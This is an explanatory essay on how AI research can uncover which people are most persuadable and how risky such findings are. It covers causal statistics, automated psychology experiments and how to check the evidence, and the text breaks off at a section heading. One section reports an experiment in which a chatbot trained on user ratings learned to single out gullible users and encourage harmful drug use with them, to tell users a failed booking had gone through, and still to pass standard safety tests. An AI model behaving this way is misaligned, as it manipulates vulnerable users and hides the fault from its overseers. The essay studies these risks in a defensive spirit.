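# AI-discovered findings about who is most persuadable: how hazardous they are and how to handle them

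## What a persuadability finding is and why it might be dangerous

A persuadability finding is a research result about which kinds of people change their beliefs or behaviour most when someone tries to persuade them. Political scientists, marketers and health researchers have produced such results for years, mostly by running an experiment and checking which participants responded. AI systems can now do much of that work. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote psychological theories and tested them in chains of experiments with human participants. A system like that could come across a persuadability finding without being asked to look for one.

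A researcher with such a result can publish everything, publish the conclusion without the details, or share it privately with people who could use it for protection. Journal editors and ethics boards have a say in that choice, and a data custodian also decides who else can run the analysis. The decision is hard because the same knowledge can be used to protect people or to exploit them. Knowing which customers give way most easily to a persuasive caller would help a bank decide whom to warn first, but it would also help a fraudster choose whom to call.

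In an invented example, a company automatically analyzes data from users of its chatbot. It finds that the tenth of users who trust the chatbot most move 2.7 points on a 100-point opinion scale after a persuasive conversation, compared with an average of 2.0 for all users. A real company with such a finding would have to decide what to do with it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, for instance by misrepresenting the facts or exploiting a cognitive bias. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion.

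Definitions of "persuasion" vary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which excludes manipulation. A broader sense that includes manipulation fits the experiments better, because an opinion scale measures how much people's views changed but not how they were changed. Akbulut and colleagues called their measure of belief and behaviour change "persuasive efficacy" because the change might come from honest argument, manipulative cues, or both.

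Even with agreed definitions, it is hard to say what counts as manipulation, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) finds that the test of "bypassing rationality" misses some cases of manipulation and includes some innocent ones. For example, people often believe what others tell them without conscious reasoning, and ordinary testimony is hardly manipulation.

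The chatbot company's most trusting users might change their views more because they take in good evidence more readily, or because they check less of what they read. Both explanations fit the figure of 2.7, but the second would be far more useful to a swindler.

### Persuadability as a difference

Someone who agrees with a message after reading it may have agreed with it beforehand. Persuadability therefore has to be a comparison: how much a given message or conversation changes a given person, compared with not receiving it. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, write the average of this quantity for one kind of person as

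$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

Here $X$ is whatever the researcher knows about people before the message arrives, such as age, voting history or a trust score, and $x$ is one value of it. $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with the message, and $Y(0)$ is the same person's outcome without it. $E$ means the average, and the vertical bar restricts that average to people for whom $X$ equals $x$. $\tau(x)$ (tau) is therefore the average change that the message causes among people of kind $x$. Without the restriction, the formula gives the average effect over everyone. When $\tau(x)$ differs between kinds of people, statisticians call this treatment effect heterogeneity. A persuadability finding is a claim about which kinds of people have the largest $\tau(x)$.

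In the invented example, $x$ is "in the top tenth for trust", $\tau(x)$ is 2.7 and the overall average is 2.0. The remaining nine tenths must average (2.0 − 0.1 × 2.7) / 0.9, or about 1.9 points, so the most trusting users move roughly 0.8 points further than everyone else. Estimating these figures requires a comparison group. For example, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an experimental study of British adults, measures persuasion as the gap in average opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI and people who did not.

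We can't observe both $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ for the same person, because each person either got the message or didn't. Künzel and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. An average effect of 2.7 points among trusting users could mean that every one of them moved 2.7 points, or that one in ten moved 27 points and the rest didn't move. Without strong extra assumptions, we can't tell from the data how the message affected any individual, so $\tau(x)$ describes only kinds of people.

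Researchers have already published persuadability findings. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from Michigan's August 2006 primary election that compared 38,218 registered voters whose households received a mailing with 191,243 in a control group. The mailing listed the household's voting record alongside the neighbours' records and promised an updated chart after the election. It raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers grouped people by past turnout, the average effect was largest among those who had voted in three of the previous five elections, while a small number of people who had voted only once seemed to react against the mailing and stay at home. The researchers concluded that a campaign with a limited supply of mailers should send them to the three-out-of-five group.

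### Targeting and tailoring

That advice affects who gets the letter but not what it says. Choosing whom to address is called targeting, and fitting the message to the person is called tailoring. Health researchers have long distinguished the two. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* describes targeted communication as aimed at a subgroup with shared characteristics, and tailored communication as aimed at specific individuals, partly by matching the content to them. "Microtargeting" means using data about individuals to do either or both.

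An ordinary political advertisement can be both poorly targeted and poorly tailored. In a hypothetical case in *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), some of the people who see an advertisement about a politician's vulgar behaviour don't care about politics, and better targeting would leave them out. Others do care but would have responded more to a different message, which better tailoring would provide.

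Political scientists often say "targeting" when they mean tailoring. In *Persuasive Political Targeting*, Druckman (2023) reviews research on matching the message, its source or its setting to the recipient, and expressly excludes cases where a campaign picks a key audience and sends it a general message. A persuadability finding helps with the cases he excludes. In the invented example, the trusting tenth had a similar conversation to everyone else but shifted their views further. Simon reports that personalising an AI's arguments did little to make them more persuasive. That result is about tailoring, and doesn't show how much a persuader would gain by choosing the right people.

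Druckman's review describes an analysis of 27 survey experiments in which general messages moved people by about the same amount whatever their age, education, gender, ideology, party or race. If persuadability were always that even, there would be little to discover about who is most persuadable. But Druckman cautions that such studies usually look at a few basic characteristics. The six here don't include trust in a chatbot, and a company with years of conversation records could test many others.

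### Four forms of the knowledge

"The finding" can mean anything from a sentence in an abstract to a spreadsheet of names. The forms below are listed from least to most usable.

| Form | In the invented example | What its user still needs |
|---|---|---|
| General statement | People who trust a chatbot more are easier for it to persuade | A measure of trust, and some idea of how much the difference is worth |
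| Profile with effect sizes | The most trusting tenth move 2.7 points, against an average of 2.0 | Trust scores, or a good substitute, for the people within reach |
| Scoring model | A program that takes a user's chat history and predicts how far that user would move | Chat histories |
| List of named people | The accounts with the highest predictions | A way to contact them |

A scoring model is any program that predicts a person's persuadability from data about them. *Regularizing Treatment Leakage for LLM-based Uplift Estimation* (2026), which covers commercial offers such as discounts, describes the usual procedure, which is to rank everyone by $\tau(x)$ and treat the people at the top. The user of such a model needn't know why anyone scores highly. Künzel and colleagues say in a footnote that in practice there is no need to identify a subgroup, because one can target the people with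 large predicted effects.

How easily a profile can be turned into a list of names depends on who holds the data. Past turnout is public record in the United States, so anyone who reads the Michigan result can make the list with a copy of the voter file. No public record shows who trusts a chatbot. The company itself could make that list almost at once, but an outsider would first have to measure trust or find a proxy for it.

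A profile can also partly replace a scoring model. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for a benign purpose, to find the "persuadables" whom a home blood-pressure programme would help most. Among 7,278 matched pairs of patients, 74.2% of those in the programme had their blood pressure under control after six months, compared with 69.0% of those outside it, a gap of 5.2 percentage points. Among the 2,053 pairs whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start, the gap was 12.2 points. Knowing only that a patient's blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start is therefore enough to identify a group with more than twice the average benefit. The researchers trained models to predict who would gain, then used the models' top features to write a rule by hand that was simple enough for a clinic to use directly, and tested it alongside the models. Such a rule fits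 in a paragraph of a published paper, so a researcher who withholds the trained model but publishes its top features may be withholding little.

### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem an "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information. A false persuadability finding can also do damage, but of a different kind, and the first remedy for it is better statistics.

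Several of Bostrom's categories fit the forms in the table. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a scoring model or a list of names. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person could act on without the details, as the bare statement about trust might be. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a possibility that is already known. Con artists presumably know that trusting people make good victims, but a paper that measures the effect of trust and ranks it above fifty other traits would save them some searching. Bostrom also mentions social science, writing that better prediction of what triggers social unrest could be used for good or ill.

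None of this is a case for secrecy. Bostrom's paper catalogues the harms but doesn't try to estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response", since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms, and he warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to its value.

Dual-use research is research whose results people can use both to help and to harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that the answer varies by field and depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders because the maker can fix the program and send the fix to every user. There is no comparable fix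 for a trusting disposition. Warnings and safeguards are possible, but they have to work person by person.

Most rules about dual-use research were developed for biology. The United States government's definition of "dual use research of concern", which *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes, covers life-sciences research that others could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The standard example is a recipe for a dangerous pathogen, which a single malicious reader could use to cause a catastrophe. A persuadability finding isn't life-sciences research, so the definition doesn't cover it, and it would cause harm in a different way.

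The harm falls on individuals, one conversation at a time, and in matters of opinion it is usually small. The invented finding is worth 0.7 of a point over the average. In the real field test reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. But someone who gives in to a fraudster once can lose their life savings. Akbulut and colleagues also note that low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society. As they describe it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that exploit people's vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely. A slight push to each of a million people might never meet that threshold. Akbulut and colleagues argue for also counting "process harm", the wrong done to someone whose judgement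 a manipulator tries to subvert, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Tracing the harm is harder still. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation is most dangerous when the target does not fully realise how or why someone is shaping their judgement. Many victims will therefore have nothing to report. Even if a victim suspected something, there would be no record of $Y(0)$, what that person would have believed or bought without the message. An investigator with data on thousands of people might show that a campaign shifted a group, but could rarely show that it shifted a particular member. It would be even harder to show that the campaign had used a published paper to choose its targets. The chatbot company could therefore contribute to a good deal of harm by publishing its finding and never learn that it had, whereas a laboratory that released a pathogen recipe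 might learn of its mistake from an outbreak.

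## How AI systems discover who is persuadable

AI systems can discover who is persuadable in three ways. They can do research by proposing a theory about what moves people, testing it on participants or on records of past behaviour, and writing up the result. They can infer traits from what someone types, which turns a general statement such as "trusting people are easier to persuade" into a judgement about a particular user. They can also learn in training to treat susceptible users differently, if doing so earns better ratings. Such training needn't produce a written finding, so an editor or ethics board may have nothing to review.

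### Automated experiments

Psychology is easier to automate than many other sciences because many of its experiments run online and researchers can write many of its theories as short programs that predict what a person will choose. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* introduces Auto-Psych, a system that takes advantage of both. Users give it a task, such as judging which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random, and a few "seed" models from the psychological literature. Auto-Psych then runs two loops, one inside the other.

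The outer loop runs the experiments. It picks the questions with the highest expected information gain, meaning those whose answers should help most in determining which of the current rival models is right. These tend to be questions for which the models predict different answers. Software then builds the experiment from a template, recruits participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and downloads their answers.

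The inner loop revises the theories. It fits each model to the new answers, and an AI agent acting as critic looks for patterns that the best model fails to reproduce. Other agents read the criticism and write new models, either by refining the best one or by trying a new idea. The models that predict best join the set of competing models, and the outer loop designs the next experiment around them. The researchers applied Auto-Psych to three classic tasks, with three separate runs of three rounds each.

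| Task | What participants judge | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective randomness | Which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random | 359 people in nine new experiments |
| Reference games | Which of several objects a speaker means by an ambiguous word | 1,659 people in nine new experiments, plus 50,587 trials from five earlier papers |
| Number game | Whether a new number belongs with a set such as 8, 16 and 32 | 272,700 existing responses, with no new participants |

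In all three tasks, the system produced models that predicted people's answers better than the seeds did. The hardest test was a preregistered follow-up on reference games with 1,108 participants, which compared the best model from each of the three runs with the best seed. Two of the models predicted answers better than that seed, and the third showed no significant advantage. The seed was a strong baseline because Auto-Psych had found it earlier by running the inner loop on the data from the five older papers.

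None of these tasks involves persuasion, but the best coin-flip model shows how differences between people can enter a theory even when nobody set out to study them. The seed models had no personal parameters, while the winning model has six for each participant and captures how strongly each person counts a long streak of heads or tails as a sign that a sequence isn't random. These numbers aren't a profile, because a researcher would have to link them to something observable, such as age or trust in chatbots, to say which kinds of people have high values.

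A system called AutoCog comes a little closer to persuasion, because the people in its experiments were weighing up advice. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, asked participants to choose between products that several experts had rated, and told them how reliable each expert was. AI agents argued for two rival theories of how people choose, designed experiments on which the theories disagreed, and rewrote the theory that did worse. Over five such cycles, with 250 people, the best theory's prediction error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. One of the two theories left at the end says that people weight the experts like this:

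$$w = v^{\gamma}$$

Here $v$ is an expert's stated reliability, $w$ is the weight that a person gives to that expert's rating, and $\gamma$ is a number that differs from person to person. Someone with $\gamma$ near 0 counts all the experts about equally. At $\gamma = 1$ the weights are proportional to reliability, and someone with a large $\gamma$ follows the most reliable expert almost regardless of the others. If the same habit carried over to other kinds of advice, a persuader who knew a listener's $\gamma$ would know whether to cite one outstanding expert or several ordinary ones. A study of shopping decisions would then have produced a result about persuasion that nobody was looking for.

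AutoCog also proposed that each further point on an expert's rating sways people less than the point before. The researchers confirmed that prediction in a preregistered study with new participants.

Using such a system to study persuadability would be harder than using it to study coin flips. Auto-Psych's participants could each judge 64 pairs of sequences in a sitting. A persuasion study has to compare groups, so each person provides much less information. Opinions are also noisy. Jagadish and colleagues tested the effect of noise in simulations by replacing a share of the answers with random ones and checking how closely AutoCog's theories matched the rule that had generated the rest. With half the answers replaced, the error was about as low as with none (0.011 against 0.013). With three quarters replaced, it rose to 0.029, still less than half the error of the system's starting theories.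 An automated search can therefore work despite random answers, although a two-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale may be a fainter signal than any in those simulations.

Such a system can find things that don't resemble anything in the literature. The Auto-Psych researchers generated artificial answers from deliberately alien rules, including one that rates a sequence of coin flips as more random the more heads it contains. The system recovered those rules even better than it recovered established theories. AutoCog recovered several odd strategies within five cycles, such as alternating between the options, but needed twenty cycles to approximate others.

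This makes an ethics board's job harder. One Stanford protocol covered all of Auto-Psych's experiments, although the system chose the questions as it went along. A board that approves such a project is approving a range of possible experiments, and can't know beforehand whether they will reveal who is persuadable.

### Searching existing records

Auto-Psych needed no new participants for the number game. In each round it chose 280 combinations of a number and a set, and the researchers' software revealed nine stored responses to each. A company with a large archive of conversations could run the same kind of loop without recruiting anyone.

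*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes ExperiGen, a system for searching archives of ordinary text, and applies it to persuasion. ExperiGen has two AI agents. The Generator proposes a hypothesis in plain words, such as "longer counterarguments are more persuasive". The Experimenter decides what to measure, labels each text with the help of a language model, runs a statistical test and reports the size of the effect. The Generator then revises the hypothesis, for instance to test whether long arguments succeed only because they cite more evidence. The system keeps a hypothesis only if it passes a significance threshold that gets stricter with each revision.

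One of the archives came from ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. Most of ExperiGen's results there are about the replies. For example, the first reply to a post succeeded 19.9% of the time, against 9.5% for later ones. But one result also depends on the person who wrote the post. ExperiGen divided the posts into those that made claims about self-discipline or social norms, which it called identity-relevant, and all others. It also divided the replies into those that appealed to evidence or invited the poster to test a belief, and those that did neither. The percentages are the shares of replies that changed the poster's view.

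| Original post | Reply appeals to evidence or testing | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Makes identity-relevant claims | 19.3% | 10.1% |
| Makes no such claims | 12.8% | 11.4% |

Replies that appealed to evidence were associated with a persuasion rate 9.2 percentage points higher among people who had made identity-relevant claims, and 1.4 points higher among everyone else. The first group was persuaded more often than everyone else when the reply appealed to evidence, but slightly less often when it didn't. A persuadability profile based on one kind of message could therefore lead a persuader to target the wrong people with another.

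The result is weaker evidence than an experiment would have provided, because the commenters chose whom to reply to and how. The forum's users had also volunteered to have their views challenged. But anyone who wanted to use the result could easily find the people it describes, since the identity-relevant claims are in their public posts.

Five professors each reviewed five hypotheses from a sample of ten that ExperiGen had produced from the forum, and they judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of their ratings. One reviewer found the result about identity-relevant claims "genuinely surprising". Sengupta and colleagues also tested a hypothesis from another archive on the public. A large consumer brand showed half its web visitors its usual sign-up form and the other half a form that ExperiGen's results favoured, centred on the page with a soft shadow. The new form brought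 in 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400. That hypothesis was about page design, not about which visitors are easiest to influence. Still, a company had used an automated search of its own records to produce a large change in people's behaviour, and it could have done so without publishing anything.

Someone who wanted to repeat the invented chatbot company's analysis would probably have more trouble getting the conversations than getting the agents. ExperiGen ran by default on Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download. The researchers tested ExperiGen's Experimenter on 20 hypotheses from published studies. Running on Qwen3-32B, it correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. With OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025, it validated 90% and 70%.

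### Simulated participants

Someone without data might try to generate it. AutoCog can collect answers from people, simple cognitive models or large language models that stand in for people. If the stand-ins behaved enough like real participants, an outsider could try to work out the numbers a researcher had withheld, without recruiting anyone and perhaps without an ethics review.

How well that would work depends on whether simulated people differ from one another in the same ways as real people, not just on whether their average response is accurate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play chatbot users. A small model was not realistic enough in one of their four settings, so they switched to a larger one. They also created their gullible users by instructing a language model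 to write gullible characters. That suited their purpose, but because they had built the difference between gullible and independent users into the simulation, they could not have discovered it there.

A simulated persuadability study would have a milder form of the same weakness. A language model playing a trusting pensioner draws on what people have written about trusting pensioners, so it will probably reproduce familiar patterns more reliably than surprising ones. Withholding a result that anyone could have guessed achieves little. If a withheld result contradicts common belief, outsiders could rely less on simulation to rediscover it, and they would need to test real people to know whether the simulated answer was right.

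### Inferring traits from conversation

An outsider who wants to use the finding about trusting users must first identify them, possibly through conversation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years studying how AI systems influence people, in dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI models can infer hidden facts about people from dialogue. In an earlier talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) described the institute's deduction games with 16,000 people and called AI superhuman at extracting secret information. Extracting a secret that someone is guarding isn't quite the same skill as noticing a trait they have never thought about, but both depend on picking up small clues.

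*IP-Dialog* (2025) tests something closer to that second skill. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree read 100 dialogues and tried to infer attributes of the user, including personality traits. Two AI models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than the annotators. The dialogues were synthetic, so the clues may have been more obvious than in real conversations, but today's models are much more capable than those two.

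It may also be possible to predict persuasion directly, without first identifying a trait. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) aimed to predict how far people's beliefs would change in conversations with chatbots that had hidden incentives. Its 1,035 participants talked to the chatbots about everyday problems with money, health, careers, privacy and relationships. Some of the incentives were harmful, such as drawing out personal data or encouraging dependence, while others were meant to serve the user. The study also varied whether the chatbot personalised its replies. A program that predicted belief change well from the early part of a conversation would be close to a scoring model, provided it also allowed for any change that would have happened anyway.

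This kind of inference can let others use a general finding to identify persuadable people without the original data. Suppose the invented chatbot company publishes only the sentence "people who trust a chatbot more are easier for it to persuade" and keeps its trust scores private. Another business could have a language model estimate trust from its own customers' chats, then list the customers who are likely to be easiest to persuade.

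Mistakes would make that list less useful. If only half the people on it belong to the trusting tenth, who move 2.7 points, and the rest are ordinary users, who move about 1.9, the list will average about 2.3 points. That is 0.3 points more than the average user, down from 0.7 for a list with no mistakes. Anyone deciding whether a general statement is safe to publish therefore needs to know how easily a model could recognise the people the statement describes. A trait that shows in every message, such as poor command of a language, makes people easier to recognise than one that only a questionnaire can measure.

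### Learning without a finding

Training chatbots on user ratings makes sense for companies because a thumbs-up is free to collect, and users who give more of them are presumably happier with the product. Williams and colleagues examined what else this training can teach a model.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers trained it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Then they repeated the process with the updated model. In one setting, the users described a problem to a therapy chatbot, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the drug use, while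 the other users preferred sound advice.

When every user was gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The researchers then made only 2% of the users gameable. Without being told to look for vulnerable people, the model learned to identify these users from background information in the conversation. It encouraged harmful behaviour with them and kept giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the background text implied that the gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the text didn't describe them as gullible.

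A short formula shows why a small minority is enough. Write $x$ for what the model can see about the user and the conversation, $a$ for a possible reply and $R$ for the rating. The training pushes the model towards

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a E[R \mid a, x]$$

which is the reply with the highest expected rating for a user of kind $x$. If encouragement earns the best rating from gullible users and good advice earns it from everyone else, the highest-scoring model gives each group what it rewards. How rare the gullible users are doesn't enter the formula. It affects only how many examples the model gets to learn from, and in these experiments 2% supplied enough.

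The formula resembles the one for a persuadability finding, since both describe how the effect of a message varies with $x$. But the model learns which replies get good ratings from which people, not how much anyone's beliefs change. A system trained the same way on sales or subscription renewals could learn who is easiest to sell to, and advertising systems already learn from such responses.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show that any deployed chatbot has learned to do this. Real gullible users might be harder to recognise than characters a language model wrote to be gullible. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as some small fraction of real users reward harmful answers. It seems plausible that some do, since people often like to have their views confirmed and may rate a reply before its consequences appear. Larger models,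 of up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from ratings, although the researchers tested them only with ratings from gameable users.

The bad behaviour was difficult to detect. With 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These tests rarely include the kind of user who triggers the bad behaviour. Another language model could often recognise harmful replies when the researchers showed it conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has those conversations, and the method worked less well on subtle manipulation.

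Prevention was only partly successful. Filling up to three quarters of the training data with examples of safe behaviour made little difference to the therapy chatbot. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot booked travel, this filtering had the side effect of teaching it to talk users out of the trip, whereas without the filter it learned to tell them that a failed booking had gone through.

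Publication rules can't control knowledge of this kind, because they apply when someone has a result and must decide whom to tell. Here the pattern is in the model's parameters, the developer may not know about it, and the model uses it in ordinary conversations. Rejecting every paper on persuadability would not change such a chatbot, and neither would withholding the training data once the model had learned from it.

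A researcher could still turn the hidden pattern into a finding. Williams and colleagues tested their trained model with two almost identical users, one gullible and one independent. The model gave the gullible user harmful encouragement and the independent user sensible advice. An auditor could compare many such pairs and report which traits change the model's behaviour. The report would help the developer fix the model, but it would also describe who is easiest to exploit, so the auditor would have to decide what to publish.

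It would be better to stop the model from learning the pattern. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but can't single out the gullible ones. For a chatbot that learns from its users, then, the important decisions are what it may see about them and which of their reactions count as success. A product team makes those decisions, often long before anyone would think to consult an ethics board.

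## Testing whether the finding is real

How to handle a persuadability finding depends on whether it is true. A false finding doesn't help fraudsters, so keeping it secret protects nobody from fraud. Sharing it still does harm, because a bank that relied on it would warn the wrong customers first, and a group of people could be wrongly seen as gullible. Secrecy also makes a mistake harder to find, because fewer people can check the finding. An editor or ethics board should therefore judge the evidence before debating the hazard.

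Four checks catch most errors in such findings. The first is whether the researchers compared people who got the message with randomly chosen people who didn't. The others are whether they measured the outcome or asked participants to estimate it, whether the pattern held up in data that wasn't used to find it, and how many patterns they searched through.

### A randomised comparison

A real study reached nearly the same conclusion as the invented chatbot company. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people who trusted language models more reported more change in their opinions after talking to one, as did people who were more agreeable, were more extraverted or enjoyed demanding thought more.

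In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each had four conversations with a chatbot, a week apart, for 3,080 in all. Each person kept to one topic (climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation) and one model, from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. Hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and never to let the participant change the subject, but did not give it a side to argue for. After ten turns, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion, on a scale up to 100.

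The researchers then trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict reported change from personality, demographics and features of the conversation. Its R² was 0.34, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. They also fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows each participant a personal baseline. Its fixed effects, the traits and conversation features, explained 17% of the variation. Adding the personal baselines raised this to 55%.

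None of these numbers measures persuadability, because everyone in the study talked to a chatbot. Random assignment decided which model a participant got, not whether there was a conversation at all. If $S$ is the change that a participant reports, the forest estimates

$$E[S \mid X = x]$$

which is the average report from people of kind $x$ who have all had the conversation. Estimating $\tau(x)$ would require subtracting what the same kind of people would have reported without it.

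Subtracting the change people report after an unrelated conversation can reverse the ranking of who is most persuadable. Suppose trusting people report 50 points of change after debating climate change with a chatbot and 45 after discussing recipes with it, because they tend to credit chatbots with influence. Suppose sceptical people report 30 and 15. The trusting group reports more change after the debate, but the debate accounts for only 5 points of it, compared with 15 among the sceptics. A persuader who targeted the trusting group would have chosen the less persuadable people.

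The personal baselines don't resolve this. They show that some participants consistently reported more change than others with similar traits, but either lasting differences in persuadability or lasting habits in using a slider could produce that pattern. Many participants did favour the two ends and the middle of the scale.

The paper's title therefore claims more than the study can support. Showing that language models "can persuade" someone requires a comparison with people who had no such conversation. The word "only" also requires evidence that the conversations persuaded no one else, which a statistical model in which reported change rises with trust doesn't provide. The sample is also a poor basis for claims about unsusceptible people. Of 2,644 people who registered, the researchers kept the 770 who completed all four weeks and passed quality checks, and people with little patience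 for chatbots may have been more likely to drop out. The study does offer a sensible hypothesis, that trust in AI makes people easier for AI to persuade, which others can test in a randomised experiment.

### A measured outcome

Asking people how much their opinion has changed requires them to remember their earlier opinion and know what changed it. Asking for their opinion before and after, then calculating the change, is more reliable. The question in Talk2AI also didn't distinguish between moving toward the chatbot's position and moving away from it, so a participant whose existing view grew firmer after the chatbot argued against it could truthfully report a large change.

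Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They advise readers to treat the reports as a subjective sense of having been influenced rather than a direct measure of lasting belief change. Their data support this advice, since participants who reported some change mostly stayed about as convinced of their initial arguments as before.

Even a study that measures opinions well may be measuring the wrong outcome, since a fraudster needs a payment and a campaign needs a vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. But across versions of the conversation, the effect on support for a petition was unrelated to the effect on signing it. Because this result compares types of conversation rather than types of people, it doesn't prove that the people who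 change their minds differ from the people who act. It is still a good reason not to assume that a profile based on opinions will identify those who would hand over money.

### Unseen data

A flexible model can always find patterns in the data it learned from, including accidental ones, so it needs to be tested on other data. Carrillo and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing.

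That is a real safeguard, but the researchers also used cross-validated scores to decide which of 58 candidate features to keep. The best of many scores tends to be inflated by luck, so the R² of 0.34 is probably somewhat optimistic. Testing on a sample used in neither step would show by how much.

Test results can also overstate how well a model predicts for new people if one person's conversations appear in both the training and test data. The model can match that person by age, household size and questionnaire answers, and then repeat the label from training. Splitting the data by person prevents this. A reviewer should check for it whenever a dataset contains several records per user, as almost all chatbot archives do.

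Testing on unseen data matters even more when an AI agent proposes the patterns, because an agent can read a whole archive and keep producing hypotheses indefinitely. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution*, argue that evidence for a generated hypothesis must come from data that the generating procedure never touched. They apply the same standard whether the hypothesis comes from an expert's intuition or a language model. In one of their examples, a study of judges' pretrial detention decisions, an automated procedure suggested that the decisions depended partly on how well-groomed and how heavy-faced defendants looked in their mug shots. Both ideas held up on data that the researchers had set aside. A data custodian can allow such a test by locking away the data of a random fifth of users before an agent starts work.

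### Causal forests

Once researchers have assigned a message at random, they can estimate $\tau(x)$ itself. The simplest way is to train one model to predict the opinions of people who got the message, train another on people who didn't, and subtract the second prediction from the first. But with many traits and few people, errors in the two models can look like differences in persuadability.

A causal forest searches for those differences directly. It consists of many decision trees, which divide participants by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50 or whether they trust AI. Each tree uses questions that separate people on whom the message had different effects, rather than people with different opinions, as an ordinary decision tree would. It estimates the effect in each group from the gap in opinion between those who got the message and those who didn't. Each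 tree uses a random part of the data, and averaging the trees smooths out their mistakes. To estimate $\tau(x)$ for 60-year-olds who trust AI, the forest finds the participants who most often land in the same final groups as such people, and compares those who got the message with those who didn't.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied AI conversations about real elections and used causal forests in its supplement. In the Canadian experiment, an AI argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and participants rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Among the 766 people who had the standard version of the conversation, which candidate the AI argued for made a difference of about 10 points. The researchers gave the forest 19 traits measured beforehand, trained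 it on some of the participants and estimated the effects on the others.

Trust in AI was the most important trait, and effects were larger among people with more of it. In a similar Polish experiment, the most important trait was age, and effects were smaller among older people. "Importance" here reflects how often the trees divide people by a trait, so a trait can rank first without making a large difference.

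Lin and colleagues summarise their results for a referee in the *Peer Review File* published with the paper. They found no sign that gender, education or race mattered. People who were more involved in politics were persuaded less in all the experiments, and people who trusted AI were persuaded more. But the conversations also had significant effects on people with little trust in AI, which contradicts the "only" in the title of the Italian paper.

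This is much better evidence than Talk2AI offers, but the forests compare two opposed messages with each other, rather than comparing a message with no message. They therefore can't distinguish a kind of person who moves five points towards whichever candidate the AI supports from a kind who moves ten points towards Carney and none towards Poilievre. The role of trust is also unsettled, since *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found no detectable difference between people who trusted its chatbot and people who didn't.

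### The number of patterns searched

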